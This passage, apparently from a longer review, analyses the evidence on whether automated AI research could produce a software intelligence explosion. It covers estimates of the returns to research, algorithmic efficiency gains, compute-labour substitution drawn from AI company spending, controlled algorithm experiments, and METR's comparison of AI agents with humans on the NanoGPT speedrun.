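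Even a perfect count would leave the direction of cause and effect uncertain. Researchers may move into a field because it is already advancing quickly, which would make them look more productive than they are, or they may move towards hard problems and look less productive. The standard remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for this in the chess data and found no convincing candidate.

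A more basic test is whether research input helps to explain progress at all. In the chess data it does, though not overwhelmingly. In the data for the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect on productivity. They argue that anyone who trusts the usual estimate of r for the economy must have other grounds for believing that the input measure is right, not that research is useless. The paper counts for AI are weaker evidence, because they provide only a single average growth rate, which isn't enough to run the test.

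### How fast software has improved

Software efficiency is more uncertain. Most estimates for language models measure how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If progress is 3x a year, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance, find the models that reached it at different dates, and see how quickly their training compute fell. Few models can be compared this way, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date quickly. With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million a year. Researchers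 can discard an outlier like that, but the more believable estimates come from the same small samples.

The alternative is a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. This uses the data more fully but requires assumptions about the form of the relationship. Ho and colleagues (2024) used such a model to get the widely used figure of 3x a year. They assumed that every developer has equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the error could go in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, which would turn 3x a year into about 1.13x.

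Ho and a different group of colleagues revisited the question in 2025 and estimated 6x with their main method, but 10x and 20x with two others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3x. Scher (2025) estimated 20x after considering several kinds of evidence. Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10x with all of training included, though he said he might give a different figure on another day.

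The last column of the table shows how these figures affect r, assuming that research input grows about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, software progress of 3x a year gives an r of 1.5.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range | Implied r (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5–64x | 1.5 (0.6–5.7) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2–40x | 1.5 (0.9–5.0) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6x | 2–50x | 2.4 (0.9–5.3) |
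| Scher, 2025 | 20x | 2–200x | 4.1 (0.9–7.2) |
| Ho, 2026 | 10x | 2–50x | 3.1 (0.9–5.3) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Scher and Ho (2026) give 80% intervals, while the 2025 range for the 6x estimate is the spread across families of models. Still, every range includes values of r below 1 and values of 5 or more.

Ho writes that replacing 3x yearly progress with 10x should raise r several-fold. The balanced-growth formula gives a smaller increase, because r depends on the growth rate, which is proportional to the logarithm of yearly progress. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.1 times that of 3, so r roughly doubles. Any estimate above 0.48 that used the 3x figure would still move above 1.

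The correction matters mainly for language models, since computer vision and reinforcement learning have their own growth rates. It also requires the growth rates of software progress and research effort to cover the same years and the same kind of work. Ho thinks software progress may have sped up recently. If the 10x figure describes the past two years, a forecaster shouldn't divide it by the growth of research over the past decade.

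Ho has some grounds for believing that progress is fast, despite the poor data. Several methods point to gains of at least a few times a year, and so does a simple comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. From that and similar models, Ho infers progress of 2–5x a year. This is better evidence for gains of several times a year than for 10x.

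### What the efficiency figures leave out

The 3x figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It omits post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as using about ten times the compute would have. Leaving out such gains makes the estimate of r too low.

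It is hard to say how much too low the estimate is, because a one-time gain is not a yearly rate, and companies publish too little about post-training compute to establish a trend. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3x a year for post-training, without explaining it. If that were right and the gains multiplied, total progress would be 9x a year, close to Ho's guess. But if post-training progress is counted in the output, post-training researchers should be counted in the input. If their number has grown faster than the rest of the field, counting both would raise r by less than the table suggests.

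Ho and Whitfill also assume that software has improved at a constant rate, and they call the evidence for this quite weak. If progress has been accelerating, growing research effort has sped it up more than harder ideas have slowed it down, and r is higher than the ratio of the growth rates. If progress has been slowing, r is lower, as with Stockfish. Reasoning models may have accelerated progress, which would make the usual estimate too low. They may instead have been a single lucky discovery, like the jump in chess in 2020, and an average growth rate doesn't distinguish the two.

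Other errors make software progress look faster than it was, which makes estimates of r too high. Developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work. Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction, because the benchmark gains generalize to some extent.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a related problem. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The implied gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't by itself let a developer exceed the best existing model with the same compute, which is the kind of progress an explosion would require. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

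After full automation, the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a trained model needs to do its work, so training efficiency is not quite the right quantity to use. Using it also reintroduces uncertainty about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

Ho and Whitfill note that the answer might be large, in which case the historical r understates the feedback. But a direct measure of intelligence might have grown much more slowly than training efficiency, which would give a lower r. The error could go in either direction, and a better count of papers or models would not reduce it.

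### Compute that grew alongside research

Using paper counts alone attributes all progress to research effort, but the compute available for experiments was also growing rapidly in the same years. Suppose the number of papers doubles each year, experimental compute quadruples, and software efficiency triples. Counting only papers gives an r of 1.58. If labour and compute contribute equally to research and σ is 1 (the middle case), the combined input grows 2.8-fold a year and r falls to 1.06.

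With hardware fixed and these equal weights, an explosion requires an r above 2, so the historical data that seemed to imply an explosion now implies a fizzle. This error can easily be larger than the gap between 1 and most estimates of r, and it always makes the paper-count estimates too high as a guide to a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson considered this problem before he and Eth published their joint estimate, and thought the correction should be moderate. He argued that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Because those runs grew along with the supply of chips, companies could not run many more such experiments than before. He also thought the problem did not affect improvements in post-training. Even so, he reduced his median estimate of r to about 3.

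He then gave another reason for a lower estimate. Each increase in hardware let researchers try methods at a new scale, and they may have been picking the easiest improvements each time. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to look for further improvements at scales others had already explored. So β may have been lower historically than it would be during a software intelligence explosion.

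Ho raises a stronger version of the objection. Some algorithms save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs, so developers who trained larger models with such an algorithm would appear to make continual software progress without finding anything new. Controlled experiments partly support this, though only at small scales. If the effect is large in practice, part of the 3x or 10x a year is due to hardware and should be excluded from r.

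This largely offsets the correction from 3x to 10x. Ho thinks the net effect on the chance of an explosion is unclear, but he came to consider one less likely. He doesn't rule it out, partly because the argument may apply less to improvements in data. A company might make rapid progress by building better training environments for its models, without needing a larger training run each time.

### The value of a longer record

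More years of the same data would reduce random error. Suppose progress is 3x a year and the efficiency estimates at the start and end of the record are each typically off by a factor of three, independently of each other. The average growth rate would then be off by about 28% over five years and 14% over ten, and the random error in r would fall with it. But a longer record would not remove the bias in r if half the progress came from compute, or if the count grew faster than real research effort.

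A longer record would also do little to separate λ from β if growth stayed steady. In the US productivity data, research input and productivity moved together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that Erdil and colleagues consider 67 years of data equivalent to about three independent observations for this purpose. At that rate, another decade would add about half an observation.

The chess estimate is better than the others because Stockfish has hundreds of measurements, and because testing and efficiency did not rise at the same pace. A similarly useful record for language models would need frequent measurements of efficiency over periods in which research effort and compute changed at different rates. AI companies hold most of the information about effort and compute internally.

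New public data are also becoming harder to interpret. AI systems now do part of the research, so the number of human authors understates research input, while the number of papers may overstate it because AI helped to write some of them. Extending the series beyond 2025 therefore requires an estimate of how much AI contributes, which the historical data were supposed to help forecast.

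## Company records of staff, compute and spending

How an AI company divides its research budget between people and chips is evidence about how much each contributes. Economists have long used such choices to study other industries. The method requires the quantities and prices of labour and compute, and the assumption that companies do their research as cheaply as they can. It does not require data on the effective research input E, which nobody can observe.

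If a company minimises its costs, the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much research as the last dollar it spends on staff. Otherwise it could get more research for the same total by moving money from one to the other. In the formula for E, doubling both inputs doubles E, so for such a company each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which E rises when that input rises by 1%. A company that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute would get about 0.67% more research from 1% more compute, and 0.33% more from 1% more labour.

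A single year's shares are no evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution. To estimate it, an economist has to see how companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. Cost minimisation implies

log(C/L) = σ · log(w/p) + constant

where C/L is compute per researcher, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If σ is 2, companies use four times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of spending rises. If σ is 1, they use twice as much and the shares stay the same. If σ is 0.5, they use only 41% more, so compute's share falls even though they are buying more of it.

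The constant depends on how productive labour is relative to compute, so biased technical change, the obstacle that Diamond and colleagues analysed, shifts it. An economist who treats the constant as fixed will mistake the shift for a response to prices.

### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ for frontier AI companies. They used one observation per company per year for four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

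Few of Whitfill and Wu's numbers are direct records. Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements give total staff spending for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which they divided by headcount to get an average wage. For other companies and years, they estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price per unit of computation of the chips each company was probably using. Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the models a company released that year. They assumed that research compute, arguably the most important variable, was a third of training compute for every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

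The first version of the analysis uses the equation above, with a separate constant for each company. It estimates σ at 2.583 (standard error 0.341), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. It estimates σ at −0.103 (standard error 0.176). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

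When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for uncertainty in the underlying data, the standard errors rose to 0.657 and 0.419. The first estimate was still more than two standard errors above 1, and the second more than two below it, so random error doesn't explain the conflict.

An invented example shows how one company's record can support both answers. Suppose that over some years wages stay constant and the price of compute falls tenfold. The company's staff grows fourfold, and its compute for training and for research each grow a thousandfold. Compute per employee has risen 250-fold while its price relative to wages fell tenfold, which gives a σ of 2.4. But if the company puts its training compute into one large run a year, that run is also a thousand times larger, so an experiment of near-frontier size costs a hundred times as much as before. The company can run only as many of these experiments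 as before, but it has four times as many employees. Experiments per employee have therefore fallen to a quarter while their relative price rose a hundredfold, which gives a σ of 0.3.

The two versions differ in whether the experiments researchers need are assumed to grow along with the largest models. In the first version, a unit of compute is equally useful for research however large those models are, while in the second it becomes less useful in proportion to their size. Researchers can still learn from smaller experiments in the second version, but the smallest useful experiment must stay a fixed fraction of the largest training run, such as a thousandth. Whitfill and Wu did not test either assumption. The growth of the largest models is itself a technical change that may make research need more compute, and the two versions amount to guesses about how much more.

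Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. The estimate changes drastically, which is evidence against the first version. This supports the second version only weakly, because nobody measured the number of near-frontier experiments. Research compute was set to a third of training compute, so that number can't change. The research compute figures then cancel out of the regression, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time.

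There is good reason to doubt the ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that companies use a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Its evidence includes the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the stock market in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If so, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for research as for final training, instead of a third as much.

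Part of this gap may come from definitions, since spending that a company labels as training can include experimental runs. An error in the ratio would also not matter if it was always by the same factor, because each company's constant would absorb it. But if the ratio rose from a third towards nine during the decade, the number of near-frontier experiments grew by up to 27-fold, while the second estimate assumes it stayed the same.

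The conflict between the versions persists when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or the method. The table gives the standard errors in brackets.

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
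| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses the possibility that better research methods raised both wages and compute use. It uses only the wage differences that follow from general pay for skilled workers in each company's area, which should have little to do with AI research methods. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't correct the research compute figures. The standard errors are also less reliable than they look, because most are adjusted for correlated errors within each company, and that adjustment works poorly with only four companies.

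### The returns to research at OpenAI

Spending shares can also help estimate r, because they provide the weights for averaging the growth rates of labour and compute into a growth rate for E.

Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI, using the period since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the continuous growth rate of compute at about 1.3 a year, which means it multiplied by 3.7 each year. The rate for staff was 0.85 (2.3x a year), and the rate for software efficiency was 1.1 (3x a year). With a compute share of 0.67,

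r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is lower than their estimates from paper counts, mainly because OpenAI's inputs grew faster than the literature. Research outside OpenAI probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

The compute share comes from OpenAI's reported spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, added pay in shares and used a broader definition of R&D, and they averaged the two. More recent company accounts give similar figures. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, a compute share of 59%. The staff figure is everything left over after compute, so it may include other costs, and the true compute share may be higher. Compute's share was 75% at MiniMax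 in the first three quarters of 2025 and 72% at Z.ai in the first half.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), an early study now mainly of historical interest, found a smaller role for compute. It used 136 computer vision results published between 2012 and 2021, rather than spending data, and related the improvement in each to the compute used and a measure of its authors' quality. Its estimates implied that a cost-minimising company would spend 29–44% of its research budget on compute, and its values of σ were close to 1. But it counted only the compute used to train the published model, not the compute used for the experiments behind it. It also estimated σ with an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so the result would be less reliable if the true value were far from 1.

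### What a compute share of two thirds would mean

If σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and compute's share is two thirds, doubling research labour on a fixed stock of chips raises E by only 26%. Software progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, or equivalently if one third of r is above 1. Multiplying by one third lowers the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32. Ho and Whitfill find that this correction puts all their estimates below 1, including the estimates from paper counts that had seemed to favour an explosion.

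Faster software progress doesn't easily reverse this. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, OpenAI's inputs would imply an r of 2.0, or 0.67 after the correction. At twentyfold a year, the corrected figure would be 0.87, and it would reach 1 only if efficiency grew about 31-fold a year. With a compute share of 59%, growth of about 15-fold would be enough, while a share of 75% would require about 115-fold. Uncertainty about compute's share therefore matters as much as the dispute about the speed of software progress.

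The correction also depends on σ being 1, which neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates supports. If σ were 2.6, r would only need to be above 1. If σ were near zero, even a very high r would not be enough unless software progress increased the number of useful experiments.

Companies may also not be minimising costs as the method assumes. They have grown so fast that they may not be able to hire all the researchers they want, and Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, so chip prices aren't competitive. One critic of Whitfill and Wu's study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%. If so, a cost-minimising company would spend about 2.4 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but Anthropic seems to spend more on compute. On the critic's numbers, compute's true weight would be about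 29%, and r would only need to be above 1.4. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much the required r could change if compute's share of the budget differs from its elasticity.

### From present companies to takeoff

Before these estimates existed, the argument for a compute bottleneck relied on data from other industries. Epoch AI's researchers took Oberfield and Raval's estimate for US manufacturing, a σ of about 0.7, and argued that at this value a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that such estimates provide little evidence about AI research, and that bottlenecks there are probably weaker.

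Davidson's main test is the maximum speed-up that unlimited research labour could produce on today's chips. With equal weights, the manufacturing estimate implies a maximum of about sixfold. He was told that economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between roughly 2 and 100 times. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible and is doubtful about anything below 30. He argues that unlimited researchers could think of better ideas, design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system, while the managers of a washing machine factory have far fewer ways to get more from their existing equipment.

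This argument rests on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum is low. It also depends on the equal weights. If compute's weight is two thirds, as the company accounts suggest, a ρ of −0.2 limits progress to 7.6 times today's speed instead of 32, and a ρ of −0.15 limits it to 15 times instead of 100. With that weight, a maximum of at least 30 requires a ρ above about −0.12, so the lower end of Davidson's range, −0.2, would be too pessimistic by his own test.

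Company records also measure the effect of having more employees, whereas takeoff would bring researchers who are smarter and think faster. Whitfill and Wu's estimates have the same limitation, because they treat all labour as equal in quality. Better researchers might be able to replace compute even if more researchers of the same quality could not. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence for that figure.

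Davidson also thinks the standard formula puts too much emphasis on the weakest link. Companies could improve AI through small experiments, better data or better software around an existing model, and only one of these routes has to avoid the bottleneck. A company with abundant AI labour would move its work to that route. Existing records come from years when chips were rapidly becoming cheaper, so companies had little reason to develop methods that use a lot of labour and few chips. Even with these arguments, he gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone would deliver a gain equal to 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

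### Experiments that get cheaper

One of Davidson's objections, that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, would change the model. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. E then doubles regardless of the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, just as it would without a bottleneck.

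This also affects Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, because the price of an experiment would have fallen faster than the price of chips. When they recalculated σ with a price that assumes software efficiency doubled every eight months, it fell from 2.58 to 0.893, with a standard error of 0.103. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but the estimate went from above 1 to below 1.

The recalculation seems incomplete, however, because it adjusts the price of compute but not the quantity. If better software doubles the number of experiments a chip can run, it halves the price of an experiment and also doubles the company's effective compute. The same growth rate should therefore be added to both compute per employee and the relative price. Since compute per employee was already growing faster, this moves the ratio of the two growth rates closer to 1 but can't take it below 1. If all the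 data followed steady trends, the full adjustment would give a σ of about 1.5. Compute and labour would still be substitutes, though much weaker ones than in the original estimate.

The adjustment makes no real difference to the version with near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms let a company do more with its research compute, but also more in its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of near-frontier experiments therefore stays the same. A sceptic can also use this point against Davidson's objection.

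Davidson gives two answers. First, researchers may learn to draw conclusions from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

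The second answer is reasonable evidence against a σ near zero, but it isn't conclusive. Experiments at a few leading companies may matter more than the world total, and those companies' share of compute may have changed. Estimates of software progress are also so uncertain that a moderate slowdown could easily go undetected.

After full automation, a company could also stop making its largest models more capable for a while. Training models of the same capability, and running experiments on that scale, would then take less and less compute. But experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are trained models doing work, and training and running models may not become more efficient at the same rate. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly would limit progress.

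### Changes in the supply of compute

Nearly all the existing records show compute becoming more abundant relative to labour, the reverse of what would happen in a takeoff. Unless compute budgets were assigned at random, the most useful evidence would come from a period when a company kept hiring while its compute grew unusually slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Their model assumes that research progress depends only on experimental compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Because compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would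 eventually halve the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

Such a slowdown would provide some evidence about the bottleneck, but perhaps not much. Suppose the growth rate of OpenAI's compute fell from 1.3 to 0.65 a year while staff growth stayed at 0.85. Software progress would eventually slow by 50% if compute is the only input, and by 38% if σ is 1 and compute's share is two thirds. Published estimates of yearly software progress vary from threefold to twentyfold, too widely to distinguish these cases. Capability trends couldn't be used instead, because smaller increases in training compute would slow them even if research continued as before.

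Hiring might slow at the same time, which Whitfill and colleagues think is plausible because similar forces drive spending on staff and compute. If both growth rates halved, software progress would slow by 50% under either assumption, so the slowdown would provide no evidence about which is right.

A compute shortage caused by limits on chip production would be more informative, because it would have little to do with changes in research methods. Companies with rising revenue might also keep hiring during the shortage, which would raise the ratio of labour to compute, the direction that matters for takeoff. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world produces.

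Researchers could also compare companies that already differ in compute, but companies with few chips can copy ideas from those with many. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. This suggests that even a company that can copy others has trouble doing without its own experiments.

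The spending shares also hint that σ is below 1. Researchers probably cost less relative to chips in China than in the United States, yet staff account for a smaller share of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai than at Anthropic. But these are only three companies of very different sizes, and Anthropic's staff figure is doubtful.

Better records would help with some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks revenue, staff and compute, and includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which could help separate researchers from other employees. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by role and seniority, and spending on experiments over time. They also ask companies to publish how much compute they use to run AI systems for research, on which they found no public data. Without that figure, nobody can measure the labour input correctly,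 because AI now does part of the work.

With such data, economists could replace the fixed ratio of one third with a measured one and check whether the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher fell. They still wouldn't know how small an experiment can be and remain useful, because a company's accounts don't show what it could have learned from smaller experiments.

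## Controlled experiments on algorithms and research budgets

In the historical and company data, chips, researchers and methods all grew together. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. For example, they can train the same small model with and without an innovation to see how much compute the innovation saves. Or they can give similar teams different amounts of compute to see how strongly research depends on compute.

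### Algorithms at different scales

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether language models improved through many small innovations or a few large ones. They replaced one modern component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text as accurately as before.

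| Older component | Newer component | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44x |
| Normalization after each layer | Normalization before each layer | 1.87x |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm (a simpler normalization) | 1.09x |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05x |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67x |

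These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reversed the changes in activation, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule together, the loss was 1.33x, not the 3.55x they would expect from multiplying the individual results. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Multiplying the published gains of separate innovations will therefore overestimate software progress.

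Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. (LSTMs were a common type of neural network in language research before the Transformer.) The modern components helped by about the same factor at every size tested, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9x at a low level of performance to 29x at a higher one. The fitted curves imply that this advantage roughly doubles each time compute increases tenfold.

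They found a second scale-dependent gain by calculation, without training any models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Following the older advice takes more compute to reach the same performance, and the gap grows with scale. At 2023 levels of compute, it takes about 3.7x as much.

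Extrapolated to 2023, the gains are 352x from the switch to Transformers, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6x from everything else, including 2x from other studies. The total since 2012 is about 3,360x. At small scales, the measured total is only 7.9x, or about 76x with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers (which split text into units) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word). The historical estimate by Ho and colleagues was 22,000x.

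If we again assume that research input grew 2.1-fold a year, a gain of 3,360x over eleven years implies an r of about 1.0, and a gain of 76x implies about 0.5. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have experienced neither average. At 2023 levels of compute, switching to Transformers in 2017 would have brought a 352x gain at once, while later innovations would have brought less than 10x over the next six years. Those six years alone also imply an r of about 0.5, so an estimate of r for a fixed supply of chips depends heavily on whether the period includes 2017.

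All these values of r are probably too low, because the experiments leave out post-training and changes in training data. The 2023 figures are also uncertain, because they extend the curves from around 10^17 operations, the largest scale tested, to 10^22. If the difference between the slopes of the Transformer and LSTM curves changes by 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485x to about 36,000x.

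The slope for LSTMs could be wrong because few researchers have studied how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by dropping a standard LSTM setting that hurt performance and checking that a second layer didn't help. But they acknowledge that better settings might still narrow the gap, as later work did for the SGD optimizer. Their finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust to these checks than their estimate of the total gain.

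Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

### Two explanations for scale dependence

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean for takeoff. The usual assumption is that capabilities equal A·T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

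C = min(A, T)·T

Here C stands for capabilities, not experimental compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capabilities as they do in the usual model. Once A reaches T, further improvements don't raise capabilities until the developer gets more training compute. If T is 100, capabilities can't exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

The two models can also produce the same record. Suppose A is already far above T, and training compute rises from 100 to 400, which raises capabilities from 10,000 to 160,000. A researcher who divides capabilities by compute will find that efficiency rose fourfold, although the algorithms didn't change. If the supply of chips stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop, and a million automated researchers couldn't restart it.

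Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. In that case, progress at small scales was slow because researchers focused elsewhere, so it doesn't show how much progress was possible.

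One way to test this is to measure how fast people improve algorithms at a fixed scale. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) describes it as a small-scale version of language model pretraining. Contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes in 2024 to 1.4 minutes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold improvement from the release of GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

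This is much faster than the small-scale progress that Gundlach and colleagues found, and it supports the hopeful explanation. The support is limited because the contest measures time, so code that uses the chips better counts as progress even if the model needs just as many operations. Contestants also took many of their improvements from other projects, including some with far more compute.

### Automated research on NanoGPT

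The speedrun also lets researchers compare people with AI agents on the same problem. METR (2026) did this with a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human for the same money only below that budget.

To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. A language model that estimated the effort behind each contribution gave a similar figure. METR considers the estimates highly uncertain, but its main conclusion doesn't depend on them much. If the agents' progress levels off at a 1% improvement, doubling the assumed human cost doubles the expenditure horizon but leaves the improvement at 1%.

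METR gave the agents six long runs, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR retested their final algorithms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of at most about 1.2%. *METR introduces a new metric*, The Decoder's news report on the study, puts the value of all human effort on the contest at about $250,000 and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

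Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This may not indicate a compute bottleneck, because METR gave the agents constant access to four machines with eight chips each and thinks the agents used them wastefully. Cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much either, because the agents' progress levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues infer that today's agents soon stop benefiting from extra compute for reasoning.

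Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can't reach the high branches, while a human is slower but can reach everything. The share of apples still on the tree is

h·e^(−u·x_H − v·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−u·x_H)

where h is the share within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and u and v are the rates at which they find apples. (The original uses λ for h, which has nothing to do with the λ in the equation for research.)

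Suppose agents can reach only 30% of the improvements but search ten times as fast as humans for the same money. With a budget that lets humans find 13% of the improvements, agents find 22%. With about two and a half times that budget, both find 29%. Beyond that, agents find almost nothing more, while humans keep finding improvements. A second agent run is therefore worth much less than the first, even if the first is worth a week of human work. The calibration is very rough, because Cunningham and Shetty value a run at about a week of human work in one passage and about a month in another.

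The model assumes that agents have a limited reach, so it can't be evidence for that claim. METR's runs do support it, but only for one problem. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, got a larger gain when he let an agent work for about two days on his code for training a small model. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11% faster. His code had probably been optimized less than the speedrun's, so more of the easy improvements would have been left, which would fit the model.

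In the standard equation, AI that helps with research speeds up progress for as long as it keeps helping. In the apple-picking model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human rate until a better generation arrives. The jumps could still add up to an explosion. For that to happen, according to Cunningham and Shetty, each doubling of the agents' time horizon, as measured by METR, has to improve their research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon.

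We can infer little about r after full automation from the plateau on NanoGPT, because agents could then reach every improvement a human can, so h would be 1 and the plateau would disappear from the model. A low expenditure horizon today is evidence about how far automation has progressed, but not about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

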